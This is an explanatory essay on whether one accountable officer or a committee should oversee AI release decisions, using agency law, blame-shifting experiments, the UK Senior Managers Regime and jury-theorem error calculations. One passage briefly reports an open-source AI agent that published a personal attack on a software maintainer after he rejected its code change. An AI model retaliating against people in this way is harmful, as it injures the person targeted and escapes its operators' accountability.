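# One accountable overseer or a collective body: who should oversee AI

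## The two forms of oversight and how to tell them apart

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who did not build a system check the work of those who did, and can object to it, delay it or stop it. Institutions can arrange this in two basic ways. They can appoint a single accountable overseer, an identifiable office-holder who makes the decision and can be made to explain it and bear consequences for it. Or they can set up a collective body, such as a commission, board, committee or assembly, that makes or shapes the decision under a common rule.

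The choice is older than AI. Miller (1988), in *The Debate over Independent Agencies in Light of Empirical Evidence*, recalls that the early United States Congress tried to run the country through multi-member panels, then replaced them with single executives when the panels proved ineffective. In 1887 Congress returned to the collective form with the Interstate Commerce Commission, and dozens of commissions followed. Either form can be given the same job. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a professor, proposed a regulator for consumer loans modeled on an existing multi-member commission. Congress took up the idea after the financial crisis but put a single director in charge, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Seila Law LLC v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020).

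### One release decision, made in two ways

Suppose a company wants to release a new AI model. Its testers report that the model gives some help to a person trying to make a dangerous pathogen, and that the safeguards stop most but not all attempts to get that help.

With a single overseer, the file on an AI system goes to a named safety officer. She reads the results, questions the engineers, and signs an approval or a refusal with her reasons. With a collective body, five people receive the same file, argue over it, and vote three to two for release. The outcome may be the same, but a later inquiry would find one signature in the first case and three votes in the second, along with two dissenters who could explain their objections.

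That sketch still leaves out most of what matters. Five questions fill it in.

1. How many people decide? The count covers those with a vote or a required signature. It leaves out the staff who prepare the file and the experts who comment on it, however much they influence the result.

2. By what rule do they decide? A three-to-two vote releases the model under majority rule and stops it under unanimity, where each member in effect holds a veto. Attendance matters too. The old default in American law is that a majority of the members makes a quorum (the minimum number who must be in office or present before a body may act) and a majority of that quorum may act. With three of the five in the room, two votes are then enough to release the model.

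3. Is the power advisory, blocking or final? An adviser recommends and someone else decides. The holder of a blocking power can stop a release but cannot order one. A final decision settles the matter in both directions, at least until a court or a higher authority reopens it.

4. Who can remove the deciders, and on what grounds? A safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss at any time is in a different position from one who serves a fixed term and loses the post only for neglect or misconduct.

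5. Who must answer for the result? Accountability here means a relation in which an overseer must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A name on a document falls short of that if nobody can question the person who signed.

The first question alone does not identify a single accountable overseer, because the fifth must also have a satisfactory answer. Warren's agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had a single director who was not very accountable, because hardly anyone could call the director to account. The president could dismiss the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court majority described an official with "no boss, peers, or voters to report to". That description is overstated, since the director could still be dismissed for neglect.

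A collective body can also fail the fifth question if each member can plausibly say the others were responsible. Diffuse oversight is oversight shared among several people or bodies, none of whom is answerable for the whole decision. Oversight by a committee need not be diffuse. For example, a legislature can summon all five members of a committee, read the record of their votes and replace them.

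### Where the two forms are found

Public regulators are government agencies that apply a statute to private parties. They typically write binding rules, investigate, and bring cases against violators. Some have one head, like the US Environmental Protection Agency, and others have several, like the Securities and Exchange Commission with its five commissioners.

A company's board of directors is a collective body with legal authority over the whole company. It appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. Shareholders usually elect the directors, but at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of them.

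Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, bring together experts from firms, governments and universities in committees that draft technical specifications, usually by consensus. They do not rule on particular models. Their specifications gain force when a law, a contract or a large customer requires compliance. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations on a policy question. It is even further removed from the decision to release a model.

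A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to develop or release a model. It is a document, not a body, but it is included here because it names the people who decide. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is responsible for carrying out the policy, which includes approving development and release decisions and receiving reports of non-compliance. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews evidence on a model's risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can change their own answers to the five questions, whereas a regulator cannot change the statute that created it. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, one of them a comprehensive rewrite.

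### Three things that are not the number of deciders

Most confusion about the two forms comes from independence. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) defines a regulator's independence as the degree to which elected officials cannot direct its policy choices. Inside a company, the nearest counterpart is distance from the executives who want the product released. The American record shows why people often assume that commissions are independent and single heads are not, and why that assumption is wrong.

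Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, went through the statutes of 81 US federal agencies. They recorded whether each had one head or several members, and whether the statute limited the president's power to dismiss them. Counting the agencies in their lists gives this:

| | One head | Several members |
|---|---|---|
| Statute limits dismissal | 4 | 19 |
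| Statute sets no such limit | 34 | 24 |

Of the 43 multi-member agencies, 19 had the protection, compared with 4 of the 38 with a single head. The two features are loosely associated. The bottom right-hand cell needs some caution, because a number of those commissions, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, had been treated as protected by courts or custom even though their statutes did not mention it.

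Having several members may itself add some independence. When terms are staggered, a new president inherits a predecessor's appointees and must wait for vacancies to replace them. But the president usually picks the chair, and Datla and Revesz conclude that it is unclear how much extra insulation the group structure provides. Carrigan and Poole list multi-member boards among several formal devices for securing independence, along with limits on dismissal, fixed terms, partisan balance and funding from outside the ordinary budget. They report that many people consider the funding most important, and they warn that formal independence can differ from actual independence.

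Two Supreme Court rulings have since made it easier for the president to dismiss agency leaders without changing how many leaders each agency has. In 2020 the Court struck down the limit on dismissing the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau kept a single director, whom the president could now remove at will. In June 2026 the Court also struck down the limit on dismissing the several members of the Federal Trade Commission, but upheld the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

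Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions of an independent agency. Miller treats protection from dismissal as its distinguishing feature and says such agencies usually have a multi-member panel as well. Lesniak, in a legal memo setting out the case for such agencies, makes having several members part of the definition. Under that definition, any argument for independence is automatically an argument for committees. It seems better to treat protection from dismissal and the number of members as separate questions. If the worry is that a chief executive will dismiss whoever refuses a release, giving a single safety officer a fixed term addresses it directly. A five-member committee does not address it if the chief executive can replace the members overnight.

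Expertise is the second feature to set aside in telling the two forms apart, because it depends on who is appointed more than on how many. Lesniak argues that a multi-member structure fosters expertise, since appointers draw on people with long experience in the field and members learn from deliberating together. The argument has some merit, because no single officer is likely to be expert in virology, computer security and machine learning at once, and a committee of five might cover all three. But five members picked for party loyalty would know less than one well-chosen scientist with a competent staff. Carrigan and Poole report that agencies led by career officials tend to perform better overall than those led by political appointees, which they attribute to the officials' deeper knowledge of policy and of the organisation. That finding is about the kind of person who leads an agency,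 and would apply to one leader or to seven.

The third is the number of separate bodies with a say. A model might need approval from a company's safety officer, then from its board, and then from a government department with its own powers. These are three overseers, some single and some collective, rather than one large committee, because no common rule joins their decisions. American policy in 2026 is an example. An executive order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models, and ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. If that is right, the United States has diffuse oversight on a national scale, because models in effect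 need a licence but no office is accountable for granting or withholding it.

### Hard cases

Institutions often have one form officially but behave like the other. The most common example is a committee with a dominant chair. In December 2021, three board members of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, tried to publish a request for information over the chair's opposition. The agency's top lawyer, who reported to the chair, refused to allow its publication. Phillips finds in *Commission Chairs* that chairs have this sort of control over staff and agenda in most federal commissions.

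It helps to ask the five questions about each power separately. The chair of such a body cannot adopt a measure alone but can keep one from coming to a vote, so the body is collective for adopting measures but has a single decider for blocking them. In a committee on AI releases, a chair who refuses to call a vote blocks a model's release if the committee must approve it, but allows the release if it goes ahead unless the committee objects. Either way, the chair should answer for the outcome, whatever the committee's formal membership.

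Suppose an advisory panel makes recommendations on the release of forty models, and the officer in charge adopts every one. She is still formally a single accountable overseer, because the power to decide is hers. Her perfect agreement with the panel does not prove that she has given up her own judgement, since the panel may be good, or its members may have learned what she will accept. Her superiors' response to a bad decision is a better test. If they accept "the panel advised it" as a full defence, she no longer answers for the result, and neither does the panel, since it never formally decided anything. Oversight has then become diffuse without any change in the rules. If they still hold her responsible and expect reasons in her own words, she remains a single overseer with the panel's help.

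An arrangement in which the chief executive must co-sign with a safety officer is harder to classify. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO jointly make the final determination on risk assessments and on the release plans that depend on them. This seems to mean that either can stop a release and neither can approve one alone. If so, they are a collective body of two that must decide unanimously, and the approval steps include no tie-break. Whether the second signature is a real check depends on the fourth question. An RSO whom the chief executive can dismiss at will may be able to refuse only once, whereas one with some protection from dismissal would have a veto.

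### Five grounds for comparing them

This distinction makes it possible to compare the two forms, and which one does better may depend on the criterion.

An error is either a wrong approval, which lets through a model that should have been stopped, or a wrong refusal, which stops one that should have been let through. Predictability is how well outsiders, such as a company planning a release, can foresee an overseer's decision from its rules and past decisions. Capture occurs when an overseer is steered away from its mandate and towards the interests of those it oversees or another narrow interest. Blame tracing is finding out afterwards who made a bad decision or could have prevented it. Responsiveness is both how fast an overseer acts on new facts and how far it reacts to the people its decisions affect, and an overseer may do one without the other.

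## Tracing blame when one person decides and when many do

The case for a single accountable overseer probably looks strongest on tracing blame, because only one person could have made the decision under inquiry. The classic version of this argument comes from the debate over the American presidency.

### Hamilton's argument, step by step

In *The Federalist 70*, a newspaper essay of March 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the plan to give the United States a single president, who would share power with no equals and need no council's consent. One of his weightiest objections to sharing executive power was that it "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility".

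1. The public can identify a single decider. When several people share a decision, each can accuse the others, and outsiders cannot tell whose account is true.

2. A decider whom the public can identify expects consequences. Hamilton had two in mind, censure and legal punishment. He thought censure mattered more, because officials become unworthy of trust far more often than they commit a punishable offence.

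3. Expecting those consequences makes the decider take more care.

Hamilton assumed the third step more than he argued for it. He described public opinion and the chance of discovering misconduct as the people's two greatest safeguards for the faithful use of power, but did not elaborate.

Hamilton's evidence for the first step came from New York, where the governor acted alone except in making appointments, a power he shared with a council. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the council's members and they blamed his nominations. Hamilton withheld the particulars to spare the people involved, so the example is hard to check. But the excuses he listed are still familiar, and a chief executive with a safety committee could just as easily say, "I was overruled by my council."

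Hamilton made an exception for the British king, who was legally unaccountable, so it made sense to surround him with councillors who had to answer for their advice. Some founders of AI companies hold enough voting power that neither shareholders nor directors can easily remove them. By Hamilton's reasoning, a committee that has to answer for its advice may be better than a single unaccountable decider.

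The argument is also somewhat weaker against a committee that publishes how each member voted, although that record would not show how much each member contributed to the result, which is harder to determine.

### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. With an AI release, one team might choose the training data, another might miss a dangerous ability in testing, a third might set the threshold for concern too high, and a committee might then approve the model based on the evidence it had. If the model caused harm, everyone would have contributed, but nobody's share would look large enough to deserve blame for it.

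Thompson rejects two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he explains that blaming only the organisation makes its members all equally guilty or all equally excused. Blaming individuals carelessly can punish people who could not have prevented the outcome, or let leaders "take responsibility" without facing any consequences.

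He proposes instead to apply the ordinary tests of personal responsibility more carefully. The first test is causal, and its standard form requires that the outcome would not have happened without the person's act. Taken literally, this test works poorly for committees. If a five-member committee approves a model's release by three votes to two, all three members of the majority are to blame, because changing any one of their votes would have stopped the release. If the vote is five to nothing, no one is to blame, because changing any single vote would have made no difference.

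Thompson therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of other acts sufficient to produce the outcome. Setting aside the unanimous committee's two surplus votes makes each of the remaining three necessary. Any member could be among those three, so every member's vote counts as a cause. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it excused one person it would excuse all the others, and nobody would be responsible for anything an organisation does.

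The other test is whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. An executive can be blamed for a subordinate's mistake that she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. People who say "I had no choice" usually mean that all their options were unpleasant, which reduces blame only to the extent that they lacked better ones.

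So the problem is real but smaller than it first appears. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick". In related work, they distinguish a void, where no one involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Fragmentation seems to describe the release example better, since the testers answer for the missed ability and the committee for accepting thin evidence. A single overseer would make little difference, because her staff would still have prepared the file.

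Thompson concedes that the harm from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed the sum of what one could fairly blame on individuals. Investigators may also have reasons not to name anyone. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had ten members from both parties, deliberately assigned no individual blame in its 567-page report. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Hamilton's first step, identifying who decided, therefore achieves little unless somebody is willing to name that person.

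Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to appoint people in advance to watch for defects in an organisation's structure and to correct or report them. If they neglect that task, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the eventual disaster. He notes that this remedy involves still more people, though their jobs are better defined.

### Delegation moves the blame

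Hamilton's second step is that a known decider will face consequences. Experiments broadly support this, but they also show that the people at the top can choose who that decider is.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, or unfairly, with nine points each for A and B and one each for the other two. In some versions A could hand the choice to B, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two losers could then give up a point to take as many as seven points away from the others. These are the average losses that A and B suffered when the split was unfair:

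| Who chose the unfair split | Points lost by A | Points lost by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A computerised die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

By handing the decision to B, A escaped more than two-thirds of the punishment, most of which fell on B. Delegating to a die protected A less, apparently because people are reluctant to blame chance. In a further version, A could get the unfair split only by delegating, yet still lost just 1.53 points.

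Players seem to have understood this. The share who delegated was 17% when nobody could punish and 56% when punishment was possible. In a ten-round version, the share rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. Delegating also earned more on average, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

The same data partly support Hamilton's third step. Where A could not delegate, the threat of punishment raised the share of fair choices from 35% to 63%. Where A could delegate and the losers could punish, 61% of groups still got the fair split. Delegation changed who took the blame much more than it changed how often the bad outcome occurred. Each version had only about 35 deciders, so small differences between versions are weak evidence.

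An AI company's chief executive who hands release decisions to a named safety officer might escape most of the blame for a bad release, even if the executive picked an officer who was likely to approve it. Delegating only the announcement seems to protect a leader less. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott tested what happens when a decider keeps the decision but has a spokesperson announce it. Recipients of an unfair split punished both the decider and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when there was room for shifting blame.

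Divided government creates similar temptations on a larger scale. *The Decline of Collective Responsibility in American Politics* (1980) describes a system in which no single official, not even the president, is responsible for outcomes. Officials in that system are continually tempted to avoid difficult decisions in the hope that somebody else will bear the consequences.

### Groups in which no single choice seems to matter

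Delegation involves two people acting in turn, while a committee's members act together, and each may take less care because the others are there.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people ten euros if they agreed to the killing of a healthy mouse. Laboratories had bred the mice and would otherwise have gassed them all, as participants learned afterwards. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, each with eight mice, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6% took it, and all the mice died.

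The effect was larger when participants chose between keeping ten euros and having fifteen euros per person donated to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation. When participants chose a second time, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

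A short calculation shows why groups might have this effect. Let the ten euros be worth 1 to a participant, let *c* be how much the deaths matter to her on the same scale, and let *p* be her estimate of the chance that she is pivotal, meaning that all seven others refuse. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Refusing is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*, since the mice die anyway unless she is pivotal. She does better by taking the money whenever *c* is less than 1/*p*. When she decides alone, *p* is 1, so she refuses if the deaths matter more to her than ten euros. If she is in a group and thinks *p* is a quarter, she refuses only if they matter more than four times as much.

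Participants behaved roughly as this predicts. The less likely they thought they were to be pivotal, the more often they took the money. Falk and colleagues estimate that about 14% refused the money regardless of what they believed about the others.

The death of every mouse is weaker evidence that groups reduce care than it sounds. If people in groups had behaved exactly like people alone, with 54% refusing, the chance that all eight members of a group would refuse is 0.54 to the eighth power, or about 0.7%. Because one person was enough to kill, nearly all the mice would have died even if nobody had become less scrupulous. The better evidence is the rise from 46.0% to 58.6% in the share of people who chose to kill, which is meaningful but much less dramatic.

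Few oversight committees use such a rule, which would let any one member release a model. If approval has to be unanimous, a single refusal is certain to stop the release, so a doubtful member cannot tell herself that her vote is futile. Under majority rule, she can tell herself this if she expects a vote of four to one, but not if she expects a close vote. Participants in the experiment also never had to explain their choices to anyone, unlike members of a committee that publishes its votes and reasons. The experiment is therefore a good argument against particular voting rules and secret ballots, but a weaker one against committees in general.

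### Whether the public sees one elected head as accountable

American judges often extend Hamilton's argument from the president to the agencies below him. They reason that if the president controls an agency, voters can hold him to account for what it does. In *Presidential Administration and the Accountability Illusion*, Feinstein (2024) counted eight of the nine Supreme Court justices sitting in 2024 as having endorsed some version of this claim, and tested whether the public agrees.

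The analysis covered 5,387 people, half of them Biden voters and half Trump voters by design. Each read one of fifteen versions of a short text about a banking regulator considering a new rule. Some versions said the president picked officials who shared his views, could fire them for any reason, and had the White House review their proposals. A control version gave neutral facts instead, such as the address of the agency's headquarters. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how accountable the agency was "to people like you".

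The agency's perceived accountability averaged 3.43 under full presidential control, below the 3.82 for the control text. Mentioning only one of the three powers made no significant difference. Insulating the agency from the president did not raise its perceived accountability either.

The study is limited as evidence about single overseers because Feinstein varied how much control the president had but did not specify how many people ran the agency. He also measured what people perceive, and an agency can be accountable without seeming so. Still, the result counts against a simple reading of Hamilton's second step. People at the bottom of a long chain may not feel that the one identifiable person at the top answers to them, especially if they can judge that person only once every four years and on hundreds of issues at once. Bernstein and Rodriguez interviewed officials in US agencies and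 reached a compatible conclusion. They found that political appointees and career staff together promoted the deliberation and responsiveness that accountability is meant to serve, without direct control by the president.

### Named people who could not have prevented the harm

The most serious objection to relying on a named person is that they may have little power over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the system and the company behind it. In one of her cases, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, operators took a panel light to mean that a valve was closed, when it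 showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

A safety officer could end up in the same position. Suppose she has two days to review a model that took months to build, she cannot order new tests, and she depends on information from the engineers who want to release it. Her signature would let people trace blame very quickly, but they would blame the wrong person.

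People sometimes punish a person for an unfair outcome even when that person could not have made it fair. In an experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2013), an intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, yet recipients punished the intermediary more than they did when the dictator chose one of the outcomes directly. An organisation that wanted a scapegoat would only need to give someone a decision in which every option was bad.

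Blame can also make a capable overseer too cautious. Suppose releasing a model would bring 100 units of benefit and carry a 1% chance of 5,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 50 units, so release is the better choice. But an officer who gains nothing from the benefits and loses her career if the harm occurs has a strong incentive to refuse. The public would seldom notice that she was wrong, since nobody can identify the people an unreleased model would have helped. Inside a company, she may well be under pressure to approve instead, if executives can dismiss her for refusing and nobody outside would learn of a reckless approval. Expected consequences lead people to protect themselves, which makes them careful, as Hamilton's third step assumes, only when the consequences depend on how well they decided.

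Blame often depends on luck. In Bartling and Fischbacher's version with the die, players who delegated lost 2.98 points on average if the die produced the unfair split and 0.56 if it produced the fair one, even though they had made the same decision in both cases.

### What a name would cure in AI oversight

Some obstacles to accountability are specific to AI. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify twenty conditions under which accountability for an AI system can fail. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer after its proposed change to his project was rejected. The agent had a human-seeming identity online, and the person running it remained unidentified for more than a week.

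Naming one responsible person would affect these conditions very differently. The table groups most of them by the likely effect.

| Likely effect of naming a person | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Cures it | Responsibility spread over teams and ranks within one organisation |
| Helps in part | Responsibility spread over suppliers and customers; staff unaware of the relevant standards; blame passed to others; arrangements that decay as staff and systems change |
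| Provides a human substitute | An AI system that nobody can sue or punish, and that cannot feel remorse |
| Changes little | Opaque or untraceable systems; systems too fast for human review; unclear law; commercial pressure; firms too powerful for the rules to reach |
| May cause it | Formal responsibility without the authority to intervene |

Nguyen and colleagues say that a clear allocation of responsibility, combined with tracking, may resolve the first condition. The rest of the sorting is an inference from their definitions. On the third row, they argue that no reform can make a machine answerable, so the law can only restrict its use or hold humans liable, possibly regardless of fault. Such liability may be a sensible way to compensate victims, but it is also close to a crumple zone by design, unless the person who pays had real control over the system or chose to profit from it.

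It does seem common for organizations to have nobody in particular responsible for AI risk, a problem that naming someone can fix. *AI and the Diffusion of Responsibility*, a March 2026 column on the Canadian legal site Slaw, reports that managers asked who was responsible for AI risk often answered "We have a committee". These are one person's impressions, but the column's explanation is plausible. Members of such committees usually have other full-time duties, meet only periodically, and produce recommendations that nobody in particular has to carry out.

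### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulation comes close to a practical test of Hamilton's argument. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards reported in 2013 that top bankers had avoided blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

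The regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Regulators must approve appointments to the most senior posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the firm must assign certain duties to a named manager. Below that level, firms must certify every year that staff in jobs that could cause significant harm are fit to do them. Boards still make collective decisions, but a manager cannot use that to avoid answering for her own area.

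If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that part of the business. It must show that she failed to take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have been expected to take. Parliament first legislated to put the burden of proof on the manager, then reversed that decision. The reasonable-steps test answers some of the objections above because it judges conduct more than luck and gives a defence to a manager who lacked the power to prevent a failure.

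Fines on senior managers have been rare. In 2018 the two financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Blame was easy to trace because Staley had made the attempt himself. The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to AI oversight. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when a failed move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. An AI safety officer who accepts a testing team's assurances without checking them would be open to much the same criticism.

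The amounts also illustrate Thompson's remaining problem. TSB had paid £48.65 million for the same episode, about 600 times as much as Abarca. Either Abarca's share of the responsibility was very small, or most of the blame was never assigned to any individual.

With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether the regime works. Few fines could mean that managers now take more care, or that regulators find cases against individuals difficult to win. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own evaluation in 2020, most firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have reasons to say so to their regulator. The government has since come to see the regime as too burdensome, and in 2025 it proposed to halve the administrative cost.

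The regulators have so far chosen to cover AI under existing roles. In 2022 they and the Bank of England asked whether firms should have a dedicated senior manager for AI, and most respondents thought the current structure was enough. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority pointed to the managers already in charge of operations and risk. This approach avoids creating a post with a title and no authority, but it may split oversight of a bank's AI use among two or three executives, each of whom could reasonably think another was watching it.

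In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happens with AI in finance. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI systems they are responsible for. Uncertainty about that assurance is the weakest point in applying the regime to AI, because a manager can take reasonable steps only if someone can say what they are. Bank executives and regulators have little precedent for deciding this when a model's own developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

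## How often one judge and a group reach the wrong decision

An overseer who is easy to blame may still be wrong more often than a committee. The classic argument that groups make fewer mistakes is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, which is better than one half. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority vote among three people is more reliable than one person's judgment, a vote among five is more reliable still, and a vote among a very large group is almost certain to be right.

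The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) likens a group's votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. Three tosses will often land mostly on the wrong side, but a thousand almost never will. If each voter were wrong more than half the time, adding voters would make the majority less reliable.

Suppose that each reviewer of an AI model approves 20% of dangerous models and refuses 20% of safe ones, and that reviewers err independently. A panel of three that decides by majority errs only if at least two of its members do. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, and the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%. The panel therefore errs 10.4% of the time, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. A panel of five errs about 5.8% of the time.

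### How many approvals to require

Majority voting is only one possible rule. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve it. If each member approves a given kind of project with probability *p*, the committee accepts it with probability

P(accept) = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

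where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. For a dangerous model *p* is 0.2, and the sum is the rate of wrong approvals. For a safe model *p* is 0.8, and the rate of wrong refusals is one minus the sum.

| Approvals required | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
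| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26.3% |

Requiring all three approvals nearly eliminates wrong approvals, but it also blocks almost half of the safe models. Requiring four of five approvals reduces both kinds of error, so a very cautious institution may do better to enlarge the committee than to require unanimity. The "any one of three" rule would apply if a developer could take a refused model to other reviewers until one approved it.

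Sah and Stiglitz show that the best *k* rises as the pool of projects gets worse and as the harm from a bad project grows. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. A two-of-three rule lets through 10.4 of them and refuses 93.6 safe models, while a three-of-three rule lets through 0.8 and refuses 439.2. Unanimity therefore prevents 9.6 wrong approvals but adds 345.6 wrong refusals, or 36 for each wrong approval prevented. It is better only if a wrong approval is more than 36 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That seems plausible for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, and much less so for one that might give poor tax advice.

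Reviews also cost money and time. If the three reviewers look at the model in turn and stop at the first refusal, the error rates are the same as under unanimity, but a dangerous model gets only 1.24 reviews on average and a safe one 2.44. Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy and note that it saves effort but may cause more delay.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that reviewers are equally able, which favours the committee. Suppose a company could appoint an officer who errs only 10% of the time. If she votes with two colleagues who each err 20% of the time, the majority errs 7.2% of the time, less often than she would alone. If the colleagues each err 30% of the time, the majority errs 13.2% of the time, which is worse. The officer and the majority are equally accurate when the colleagues each err 25% of the time. On accuracy, the case for a single overseer holds only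 if she is much better than the alternatives and someone can tell this before appointing her.

### Reviewers who read the same report

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the example. Suppose that half the time all three reviewers share one judgement, which is wrong 20% of the time, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. The majority's error rate is then half of 20% plus half of 10.4%, or 15.2%, so the committee loses half of its advantage over one reviewer. A majority of five would still err 12.9% of the time, and no committee, however large, would get below 10%.

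Shared mistakes do more harm under a unanimity rule than under a majority rule. They raise the rate of wrong approvals under unanimity from 0.8% to 10.4%, thirteen times as high, because no reviewer objects when all of them make the same mistake. An institution that requires several signatures in order to stop dangerous releases should therefore worry more about shared mistakes than an institution that relies on a majority vote.

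Reviewers who never speak to each other may still make correlated errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that influences several votes at once, such as shared evidence or training, makes the votes agree more often than they would by chance, even if people vote separately and in secret. If a company tests a model with weak prompts and reports that it gives no useful help with pathogens, all five members of a committee may read the report competently and still be wrong. In a more realistic version of the jury theorem, even an enormous group is right only about as often as its evidence supports the right answer.

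One remedy is to give reviewers different evidence, for example by having separate teams test the model with their own methods. A single overseer could do the same. If she commissions three independent tests, each wrong 20% of the time, and follows the majority of the results, she will err 10.4% of the time, the same rate as the committee of three. Much of the gain in accuracy that the jury theorem predicts from adding voters therefore comes from adding evidence. A committee still has an advantage if the risk is misreading the evidence, because if one member misreads it, the others may not.

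Discussion among committee members makes their judgements more alike, which weakens the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem requires, but it also lets them share facts that only one of them knew. Members gain little from discussion if they all started with the same company report.

### Members who leave the work to others

So far each reviewer's accuracy has been fixed, but a careful review takes effort, and committee members may leave that effort to their colleagues, which economists call free riding. Suppose a reviewer who does not study the file guesses and is right half the time. If she decides alone, studying the file cuts the chance of error from 50% to 20%, or by 30 percentage points. If she sits with two colleagues who study it, her own study cuts the majority's chance of error from 20% to 10.4%, or by 9.6 points. With four such colleagues, the reduction is only 4.6 points.

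A committee member's diligence improves the decision less than a sole reviewer's does, because her vote matters only when the others split evenly. A committee of three with one idle member is no more accurate than one diligent reviewer, and with two idle members it errs 35% of the time. Dividing the reading can make idleness harder to notice, because everyone appears busy.

Persico (*Committee Design with Endogenous Information*, 2004) points out that when one committee member gathers evidence, all members benefit, so members who consider only their own benefit will gather too little. He also finds that requiring a large majority to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. Because an AI model usually stays unreleased by default, this is a reason to doubt a rule that requires unanimous approval for release when reviewers have little time or access.

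Free-riding is a reason to prefer small committees, but not necessarily a single decider. In the model in *Appointed learning for the common good* (2022), the best committee under majority rule is small but never has just one member. In *Decision-making in Committees* (2009), Li and Suen survey the wider theory and argue that apparent inefficiencies such as delay and excessive caution can partly correct members' poor incentives.

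These models typically leave out accountability. Members who must publish and explain their votes have another reason to read the file. A single overseer has no fellow members to rely on, but she can still leave the work to her staff.

### Voting strategically under unanimity

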